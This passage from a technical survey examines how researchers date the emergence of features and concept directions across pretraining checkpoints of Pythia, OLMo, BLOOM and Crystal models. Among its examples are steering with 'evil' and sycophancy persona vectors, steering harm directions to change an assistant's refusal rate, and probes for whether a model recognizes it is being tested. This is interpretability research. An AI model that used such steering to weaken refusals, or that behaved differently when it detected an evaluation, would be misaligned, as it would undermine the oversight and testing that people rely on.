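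These figures are poor evidence of when the model acquired knowledge. The near-complete activation at the end was almost guaranteed, because features were labeled using only questions that activated them at the final checkpoint. Low activation early on could mean that the concepts were missing or that the model represented them with other directions. A change in directions is also an easier explanation for the 32-point fall after step 20,000 than the model losing and then relearning a third of its concepts. The subject labels are also loose, since all three history features, labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", also counted toward economics and philosophy.

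Sawmya and colleagues' comparison of model sizes has a similar problem. They rotated the activations of smaller Pythia models to fit those of the 12B model, then applied the same SAE. The share of active features jumped from under 5% at 160M parameters to about 95% at 410M. But the rotated activations also matched the 12B model's local geometry much better at 410M, so the jump may partly reflect the size at which the rotation starts to work.

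### A series of SAEs

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained an SAE for each checkpoint, initializing each from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each later SAE then needed less than a twentieth of the usual training, and feature numbers carried over from one SAE to the next. However, some features in a sample of 256 from Pythia-410M changed meaning during training, so the same number can refer to different meanings at different checkpoints. Many features' directions kept changing after their meanings had settled.

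Xu and colleagues also devised a measure that avoids most of the identity problem by following texts instead of directions. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens, with their contexts, that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They then measured how similar the model's activations for those tokens were at every earlier checkpoint t:

M(t) = mean cosine among the feature's tokens − mean cosine among random tokens

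Rotating all the activations doesn't change M(t), because rotation preserves every cosine. Features for a single token, such as "century", usually had a high M from step 0. Features for broader concepts started lower and rose gradually, usually without a sudden jump.

### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

A crosscoder fitted to many checkpoints uses a single list of feature activations for all of them, so features don't have to be matched across checkpoints afterwards. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including 20 from before step 10,000.

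A feature's decoder norm is the length of its decoder direction at a checkpoint, and it indicates how strongly the model has the feature there. If the feature is absent, a long direction would worsen the reconstruction and increase the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks it toward zero. A rise in the norm from near zero across checkpoints therefore indicates when the feature appears and how it strengthens.

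To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes at every checkpoint to predict whether each feature would fire. The probes' error correlated with the decoder norm at −0.87 on average, so features with larger norms were easier to decode. Dating a weak feature by its norm may still place it too late, because their design requires a stronger signal for a feature to fire at checkpoints where its norm is small. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which also follows crosscoder features through stages of training, treats these features as approximations of what the network learned.

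Most features followed one of two patterns:

- **Initialization features** exist at step 0, weaken and recover around step 128, and then gradually fade.
- **Emergent features** begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times.

The neighboring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so most emergent features begin to form after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. Trott's previous-token heads appear in the same window.

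Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000, with a typical feature's directions before and after that point nearly at right angles. They rotated more slowly afterward, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint would therefore miss most features before step 1,000 even if the model had them. This could explain why Sawmya and colleagues found so few active features in that period.

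Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, but this figure is a poor guide to how much of training they lasted for, because the checkpoints are concentrated early. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end covers 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%). One that appears at step 14,000 can cover at most 12 (38%), even if it lasts for the remaining 90% of training.

Ge and colleagues found the same two patterns in two Pythia-160M models trained with other seeds and in a GPT-2 trained at Stanford. The patterns also recurred when they used different text or only 16 checkpoints. In GPT-2, initialization features peaked later because vectors that encode each token's position dominated the activations at first. OLMo and BLOOM lacked the early checkpoints needed for the test.

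### Word frequencies before features

Loss falls quickly in the first 1,000 steps, although few new features form. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions during this period with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighboring tokens. The predictions soon came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase. Fehlauer and colleagues' results fit this account, since their Pythia models trained from different seeds grew more alike while learning word frequencies and diverged between steps 256 and 2,000.

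Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i at one checkpoint and uᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that share a direction have ½ each. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialization features were compressed to make room for new ones. The total was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary was too small, so the change over time is more informative than the level.

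### Late features and split concepts

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

Specific types of feature differed more clearly in when they arose. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond to repeated sequences, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is surprisingly late, given that Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found strong induction heads in Pythia 1B by about step 3,000.

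One possible explanation is that the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features at different times. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that fired on long passages of repeated text and contributed to induction, each during a different part of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of these features, but anyone who looked only at the last one would conclude that the concept appeared much later than it did.

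Larger dictionaries split a concept into more features. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and saw it mainly in features that fire often. Before dating a feature from a crosscoder, a researcher should look for features with similar directions and meanings at earlier checkpoints. Ge and colleagues searched for directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

### From features to a task

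To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They took the change in a feature's activation between this sentence and a version with a singular subject, then multiplied it by the gradient of the verb's score, averaged over ten points between the two versions. Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk" and for the ends of such phrases. The largest contributor alternated among three of these later features during training.

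Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features ruined performance on this task, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Random features had far less effect. In indirect object identification, removing the top features also hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues think indirect object identification requires more features to interact.

### Three model families

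In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time, using the middle layer and a sample of each model's training data.

The researchers chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject-verb agreement and in the similarity between the middle layer's activations at different checkpoints.

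| Model | Checkpoints chosen, in tokens | Change in accuracy | Tokens at the start of the plateau, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | From about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion | 1.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Gains at 2 and 4 billion, mostly flat after 33 billion | 1.1% |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Jump at 6 billion, flat after 55 billion | 16% |

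Pythia's accuracy leveled off after the fewest tokens, but OLMo's did so slightly earlier as a share of training. BLOOM's figure is the least comparable because it comes from a test in several languages, and because BLOOM has so few checkpoints that its accuracy could have leveled off well before 55 billion tokens.

Pythia's token counts appear to be rounded. They match steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at 2 million tokens per step, but the exact batch size puts the final checkpoint at 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens (steps 512 and 2,000) therefore fall before and after Ge and colleagues' turning point at step 1,000.

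### Relative indirect effect

Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know when each feature mattered for the agreement task, which decoder norms do not show. They started with a score for the model's error on a sentence:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the value of m after setting the feature to zero, minus its value before. A positive effect means that removing the feature makes the correct verb less likely relative to the wrong one. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing every feature. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

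share at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

Suppose a feature has effects of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15 at three checkpoints. The effects add up to 0.20, so their shares are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. Most of the feature's influence comes at the last checkpoint.

The shares don't show the size or sign of the effects. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, so Bayazit and colleagues looked only at features with large effects. Because the shares use absolute values, a feature with effects of −0.10, 0 and +0.10 has shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although it changed from hurting the task to helping it.

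Some of the features they annotated in Pythia-1B were:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
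| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied mainly on detectors for particular words and word pieces. Detectors for grammatical categories became more important later. New ones continued to appear between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed, so a model's features can keep changing while its performance stays level. OLMo showed the same pattern over a longer period.

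These shares show when the model used a feature for one task, not when the feature first appeared. Pythia may have had a preposition detector by 4 billion tokens without using it for agreement. About 99% of training falls between the last two checkpoints, at 4 and 286 billion tokens, so the shares can't show when in that gap a late feature became important.

BLOOM's features also became more general across languages. At 6 billion tokens, one feature detected main verbs only in English. Other features, such as one for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, mattered about equally at all three checkpoints. The ten most important features for different languages overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially for languages in Latin script. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of the shared features detected punctuation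 or parentheses.

### When a few components are enough

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a layer's activation a model needs to make the same predictions. They did not follow individual features. They tested eight checkpoints of seven models, including Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M and OLMo-1B.

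They split the activations into components with four standard methods, such as singular value decomposition, and gave each component i a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1. They then chose the weights that minimized

L(z) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where L(z) is the damage done by the weighting. In one version, L was the error in reconstructing the activations. In another, it was the change in the model's predictions. Finally, they put the weighted activations into the model and tested it on new text.

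| Weights chosen to preserve | Total weight kept | Loss of accuracy | Error in the activations, as a share of their variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

A small fraction of the components was enough to preserve the predictions, even though the weighted activations barely resembled the originals. SAEs and crosscoders learn to reconstruct activations, so many of their features may capture variation that hardly affects the output. A researcher who tracks features should therefore also measure their effects, as Bayazit and colleagues did.

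Despite its title, the study does not date any concept. Bernas and colleagues set no threshold for sufficiency and did not match components between checkpoints. The chosen weights disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00), but less in EuroBERT-210M, which predicts missing words (−0.79 to −0.62). Pythia's trend may arise simply because a model's predictions depend little on context early in training, so almost any choice of components would preserve them. A random choice of equal size would be a useful control.

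### Step 0 as a control

A model at step 0 has random weights, so any feature found there comes from the text, the tokenizer or the network's design. Heap and colleagues tested what SAEs find in such models, using Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They compared trained models with the step-0 checkpoints and with copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

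A language model labeled 100 features per SAE, using texts that activated each feature. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked. Scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, especially in Pythia-6.9B, though the gap was wider in Pythia-70M. When each occurrence of a token got a new vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

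The last result suggests why random models do so well. An untrained network still gives each token a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find features that detect particular tokens, and these are easy to label.

A better way to separate trained from random models is to measure how many different tokens a feature responds to. Let p(v) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v. The entropy is

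H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features are more abstract. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not show this rise.

Other studies also found features at step 0, including Ge and colleagues' initialization features and Xu and colleagues' single-token features. Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of their long-lasting features were already weakly active before training. Without a checkpoint from step 0, a researcher could mistake all of these for features that the model learned very early. Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia series begins at 128 million tokens, so they cannot tell whether a detector for "ans" was learned or was there from the start.

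A crosscoder that includes step 0 can assign a feature a direction there before the model has learned it, because the later checkpoints help to determine when a shared feature fires. Suppose the later checkpoints contain a feature for French text. French words have their own token vectors even in an untrained model, so the average activation on French differs from the average on other text. The crosscoder can use this difference as the feature's direction at step 0. Evidence of learning must therefore come from growth beyond the step-0 value, preferably measured on French words that did not help to define the feature.

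Step 0 is also an imperfect baseline, because training changes the scale of the weights too. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on step-0 models differed more from those on trained models than SAEs on the randomized copies did, particularly at larger sizes. Using both controls shows how much of a difference comes from weight scale and how much from learning.

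## Finding when a concept direction first appears

When researchers choose a concept in advance, such as sycophancy, they don't need to match features between checkpoints. They can extract a new direction for the concept at every checkpoint and find the first checkpoint where the direction works. The result depends on the texts, measure, threshold and checkpoint spacing they use. One team could steer a model toward evil after 0.2% of its training, while another could steer a different model toward anger only after 68%.

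### The procedure

If v_t is the direction at checkpoint t, usually a difference of means, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the texts, the layer, the controls and the onset rule before seeing any results.
2. Extract v_t at every checkpoint, including step 0.
3. Test v_t at its own checkpoint on new texts, with a probe or by steering. The two can give different dates, because a model may represent a concept before adding its direction changes the output.
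4. Compute the cosine between v_t and the final direction, to see how much the direction changed afterwards.
5. Test v_t on later checkpoints, to see whether it keeps working.

Steps 3 and 5 can disagree. A direction from one checkpoint may fail at another only because the concept's direction differs between them. Berg and Kaiser checked for this in OLMo-2-32B by building a separate valence vector for each stage of training. The pattern across stages was essentially unchanged, so a mismatched vector can't explain why steering hardly affected the base model's choices.

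### The onset rule

An onset rule turns the test results into a date. The simplest rule picks the first checkpoint where the measure reaches a threshold. Requiring the next checkpoint to reach it as well guards against a single chance result.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured onset across 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. Each probe's task was to distinguish two versions of a sentence. The onset was the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70. The last column of the table shows how well a classifier did when its only input was which words each sentence contained.

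| Difference between the two sentences | Example | Onset | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | Step 1,000 | 0.86 |
| One positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" | Step 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Mild words that become moral in context | Lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | Step 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | "handed the finished" or "handed finished the" | Step 6,000 | 0.59 |

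The concepts appeared in order of how easily they can be identified from words alone, with the easiest first. For the top two rows, the words were enough to pass the threshold. These dates may therefore reflect how easy each test set was rather than when the model learned each concept. The third date also varied from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split into training and test sets, so its lead over grammar is weak evidence that the model learned that concept first.

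Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test for moral meaning in context. He trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to above 0.70 by step 3,000 and leveled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. In the finished model it was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the classifier that used only the words. This result is much better evidence that the model had learned to combine words.

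The measured onset also depends on the threshold. At step 0, the probe for morally loaded words already scored 0.586, so a threshold of 0.55 would have placed the onset before training began.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoided thresholds by dating a concept to its steepest rise. For each pair of neighboring checkpoints, they divided the increase in the measure m by the increase in the logarithm of the step:

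slope = (m(t₂) − m(t₁)) / (ln t₂ − ln t₁)

The steepest-rise rule dates a concept to step √(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the steps of the consecutive checkpoints between which the probe's score rises most steeply. Suppose a probe scores 0.55, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.85 at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000. The last rise is the steepest, so the date is step 716. A threshold of 0.70 would give step 512, and a threshold of 0.65 would give step 256. The steepest-rise rule also has a weakness, because it gives a date to any concept whose score ever rises, even if the score stays too low to be useful.

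Changing the rule can reverse a conclusion about what came first. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They tested whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before a probe can decode the concept. They measured this sensitivity from the loss gradients, relative to a control task with random labels.

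| Date given to the loss sensitivity | Concepts where it came before decodability, 410M | Same, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Its first clear peak | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Its highest peak | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| When half of its total had built up | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Averaging dates over layers can also mislead. In Pythia-1B, the decodability of word frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of 14 layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The average date falls between these periods, when decodability was rising fastest in at most one layer. Reporting a date for each layer avoids this.

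### Persona vectors in OLMo-3

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues followed most of this procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens.

A model at this stage has not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers couldn't ask it to play a character. Instead, they described a man called Alex as having the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They combined 20 openings with five versions of the description to make 100 prompts per trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Only continuations that scored above 50 on both were used to compute the direction.

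They then steered each checkpoint with its own direction on 20 new openings. Like Berg and Kaiser, they set the steering strength as a fraction of the model's typical activation length, which varied widely between checkpoints, especially early ones.

Extraction failed at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens but succeeded at 13 billion, or 0.22% of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the steered model continued an opening about business competitors by having Alex kill them. Without steering, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could.

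The controls are evidence that the effect is real. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested random directions, and directions built from the same texts with shuffled labels, at five checkpoints and at the same strength. Both controls had effects near zero, while the real directions' effects were three to ten times as large.

The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humor requires more skill with language. But to keep the text coherent, they steered humor at a different layer and at a strength of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other traits, so these settings could explain part of the difference.

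The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but early directions could still steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Later directions tended to have stronger effects. A researcher could therefore find a working direction for a trait long before the model becomes an assistant.

The replication on Apertus-8B is stronger evidence that these directions persist than that they form early. Apertus's first published checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as OLMo-3 needed to form the directions. They already existed at that checkpoint, so they could have formed at any point before it. Most early directions also steered the finished Apertus assistant, but evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

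### Generated texts and fixed texts

The direction may appear before 13 billion tokens. A model that can't yet write coherent sentences produces no texts that pass the filter, so this method can't find a direction before the model is fluent, even if one exists. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge this and call their dates conservative.

The prompt format could also change the date. With the finished base model and the trait evil, 72% of text pairs passed the filter when the prompts described Alex, compared with 28% for story prompts and 14% for dialogue prompts. A researcher who used dialogue prompts would probably have needed a later checkpoint to collect enough texts.

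The alternative is to run every checkpoint on the same fixed texts, which works even at step 0. But fixed texts can make a direction seem to appear too early, because the words alone may separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi encountered this problem at 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They extracted directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and financial crime, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

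They scored each direction by the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along it than a random harmless one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Scores were already very high near step 0, when the model had learned nothing. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, early scores for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy violations stayed near the maximum.

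A better test used harmless prompts made by replacing only the harmful content of harmful ones, keeping the sentence structure the same. On these, the score began near chance and rose during training roughly as expected. Also paraphrasing the harmless prompts raised early scores again, which suggests that sentence structure, like vocabulary, can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

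Word cues can also undermine the test on later checkpoints. The general harm direction from step 0 separated prompts well when Pace and colleagues applied it to checkpoints from late in training. So even if a direction works at later checkpoints, the model may not have had the concept when the direction was extracted.

Random labels are a useful control, but they need testing at every checkpoint. When Pace and colleagues shuffled the labels 20 times, the average score was 0.51, close to chance. But individual scores varied more at later checkpoints, where a direction from random labels sometimes separated the prompts well by luck, so a margin over chance that is adequate at step 1,000 may be too small at step 100,000.

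Generated and fixed texts therefore tend to give opposite errors, one dating the direction too early and the other too late, so using both gives a range for the date. Fixed texts also make directions from different checkpoints easier to compare. As OLMo-3 trained, sadism became more common in the continuations it wrote for the evil trait, so changes in the texts may explain part of the change in the direction. Running the final checkpoint on the texts generated at 13 billion tokens would show how large that part is.

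### Judging a cosine of 0.3

A cosine of 0.3 between the early and final directions is far above the 1/64 or so typical of random directions in a model as wide as OLMo-3-7B, even though the angle, about 73°, seems large. Pushing an activation along the early direction also moves it 0.3 times as far along the final one, which may be enough to change the output.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil direction from descriptions, dialogues and stories, using the same checkpoint at the end of pretraining. The cosines between the three directions were all below 0.5, though all three could steer the model toward evil. Changing the prompt format can therefore turn the direction almost as far as nearly all of pretraining did.

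Cosines between later stages of training can be much higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extracted probe directions for whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. The cosine between the directions in OLMo base models and their post-trained versions was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. Cosines among the post-trained versions were at least 0.998.

Some of the low cosine could be sampling noise, especially early in training, when fewer texts pass the filter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows one way to check how many examples a direction needs. For each of 36 datasets, it computes steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from larger and larger samples and compares each one with a vector computed from 500 pairs of examples. The samples apparently came from the same 500 pairs, which would raise the cosines.

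Splitting the texts into two separate halves avoids this overlap. Let q be the cosine between the directions from the two halves. Noise in separate samples points in unrelated directions, so it lengthens the vectors without adding to their dot product on average. The reliability of the direction from all the texts is then approximately

r = 2q/(1 + q)

and the highest cosine to expect between an early and a final direction, even if nothing had changed, is √(r_early × r_final). Suppose q is 0.25 at the early checkpoint and 0.9 at the final one. The reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.95, so the ceiling is about 0.62. An observed cosine of 0.3 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.49.

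### Anger and sadness in Crystal

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much later dates in Crystal, the LLM360 model trained on text and code. The researchers extracted directions for six emotions, added them to the model's activations and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the training steps were complete, then its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before then.

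Fear became steerable about as early as anger. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. On multiple-choice questions, a direction for correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only at late ones.

If tokens accumulated evenly, 68% of Crystal's training is about 950 billion tokens, some 70 times as many as OLMo-3 needed for its evil direction. Several differences in method could have contributed:

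- **Fine-tuning.** She and colleagues briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogues first, because the base models mostly gave meaningless replies. Their dates therefore describe how a checkpoint behaves after this extra training.
- **Strength.** They added a vector of fixed length to ten layers, without scaling it to each checkpoint's activations. They also report that the best strength differed about threefold between Crystal and Amber.
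- **Extraction.** They used the first principal component of the differences between paired prompts. Early in training, it explained little more of the variation than the other components, so the vectors were mostly noise. She and colleagues report that averages can give similar results, which makes this a less likely explanation.
- **Rating.** ChatGPT scored each output against an example from the finished chat model, which counted as 10 out of 10. Early checkpoints with a weaker or different style of anger would have scored low.

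The gap between anger and sadness is harder to explain by these differences because both emotions went through the same procedure. Sadness may need a stronger intervention, though. Repeating the experiment at several strengths, each scaled to the checkpoint's activations, would test this. Applying the OLMo-3 method to Crystal would show how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the models.

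### Seven kinds of harm moving together

The seven harm directions in OLMo-3 changed at the same times, which would be unlikely if the model had learned each concept separately. When Pace and colleagues compared each direction with itself at every other checkpoint, the patterns of similarity were nearly identical for all seven. The average activations for harmful prompts also shifted most at the same checkpoints as the average for harmless ones.

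Pace and colleagues conclude that training changes the whole activation space, and the harm directions change with it. This would weaken any claim that a model "learned about violence" at a certain step, because a direction for an unrelated concept might have changed at the same time.

But part of the agreement follows from how they built the directions. The harmful prompts all came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. Let a_k be the average activation for harm of type k, a_all the average for all harmful prompts and a_safe the average for harmless ones. Each direction is then

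v_k = (a_k − a_all) + (a_all − a_safe)

The second part is essentially the same for all seven directions, and it includes any difference in style between the datasets. If it changes, all seven change with it. Tracking only the first part, a_k − a_all, would show whether the kinds of harm also develop separately.

Two other results suggest that the global change is only part of the explanation. Pace and colleagues also extracted a direction for truth at the same layer. Its score started lower and lacked the dips seen for harm, though they suspect this is due to the datasets. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, the evil and impolite directions evolved in parallel, while the sycophantic direction stayed closer to where it began. A study that dates one concept should therefore include at least one unrelated concept as a control. If both change at the same checkpoint, the change probably isn't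 specific to either.

Pace and colleagues also steered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with harm directions from six checkpoints and measured how often it refused requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the text incoherent or, after rescaling, failed to control refusals reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 (about 420 billion tokens) onward had modest effects, which is far later than the persona directions appeared. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because a model can represent harmfulness separately from its tendency to refuse, and six checkpoints give only a rough date.

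### Steps, tokens and share of training

The same amount of text can look early or late in training depending on the unit. The table shows where 12 billion tokens, roughly when the evil direction appeared in OLMo-3, would fall in four training runs.

| Run | Total tokens | Tokens per step | 12 billion tokens as a step | As a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 300 billion | 2.1 million | About 5,700 | 4% |
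| Crystal | 1.4 trillion | 4.3 million | About 2,800 | 0.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | About 6 trillion | 4.2 million | About 2,900 | 0.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 15 trillion | – | – | 0.08% |

The persona directions reported "within the first 0.22% of pretraining" appeared in a model that had already read 13 billion tokens by that point. In Pythia, 0.22% of pretraining is only about step 315, when the model is still learning word frequencies. A researcher who looked for persona directions there would find nothing and might wrongly report a failed replication. The Pythia checkpoint closest to 13 billion tokens is step 6,000.

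The best unit for dating a change depends on what is thought to cause it. Tokens are appropriate if the change depends on how many examples of a concept the model has been trained on, and steps if it depends on how many times the weights have been updated. Share of training is better if the learning-rate schedule is responsible, because developers usually stretch the schedule to fit the length of the run. Since the cause is usually unknown, a study should report all three.

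### Gaps between checkpoints

The test can only place an onset between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. For the persona directions, that range is 8.4 to 13 billion tokens. OLMo-3 checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, so no choice of published checkpoints could narrow it much. If two traits appear in the same gap, the test can't show which came first.

Some directions may appear abruptly, and the measurements before and after the change then can't show when in between it happened. In a controlled experiment in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a linear direction for truth appeared suddenly after about 7,500 training batches, long after the model had memorized its training data perfectly.

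Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a temporary change. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied when Pythia learns indirect object identification, the task in which "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is the repeated name. They compared only the scores for the two names, so guessing would be right half the time. Early in training, accuracy fell well below half because the models preferred "John". It later rose to almost 100%.

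Among the published checkpoints, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and at step 1,000 in Pythia-1B. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at that stage, so the true low point for the 160M model could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. To locate such a dip more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin used their retrained 160M model, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, which has a checkpoint every 50 steps in this period. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, after about 6 billion tokens.

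That date comes from the new run and may not apply to the original model. The new run used the deduplicated Pile and its own seed, and its loss differed from the official deduplicated model's by 0.287 at step 1,000. From step 2,000 onward, their losses never differed by more than 0.056. The dip is reliable, since accuracy also fell below half in all nine additional 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested.

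The dip seems to arise because some attention heads start copying the repeated name before another head starts suppressing it. In the official 160M model, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%.

Measuring only at steps 0, 10,000 and 20,000 would have missed the dip and suggested that the skill improved steadily. The overall loss kept falling throughout, so it would not have revealed the dip either. Onset rules should allow for such reversals. For this task, accuracy first differs from 50% when a wrong preference appears, so the correct preference starts at the first checkpoint from which accuracy stays above 50%.

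Missing checkpoints can change which features a crosscoder finds, as well as their dates. In *Learning to Read Out*, 24.1% of the features in a crosscoder for Pythia-1B's readout matrix peaked early and then faded. When the researchers fitted a new crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. In the original crosscoder, the figure was still 25.4% when they looked only at step 256 onward, so the features disappeared because the new crosscoder never learned them.

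A researcher can first test widely spaced checkpoints, then every published checkpoint around the apparent onset. If those checkpoints are still too far apart, the researcher can retrain a small model and save checkpoints more often, as Dahiya and Blondin did. Several seeds are better than one, because dating the onset to within 50 steps in one run is of little use if it varies by 1,000 steps between runs.

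## Telling apart what is encoded, expressed and steerable

A concept can have three different dates of appearance in a single training run. It counts as encoded once a probe can decode it from the activations, expressed once the model's output shows it, and steerable once adding its direction changes the output. In Crystal, for example, She and colleagues could prompt the model to express anger well before they could steer it toward anger. A study that dates a concept with a probe and one that dates it from outputs can therefore report different dates for two models that developed in the same way.

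### Hidden states and the readout

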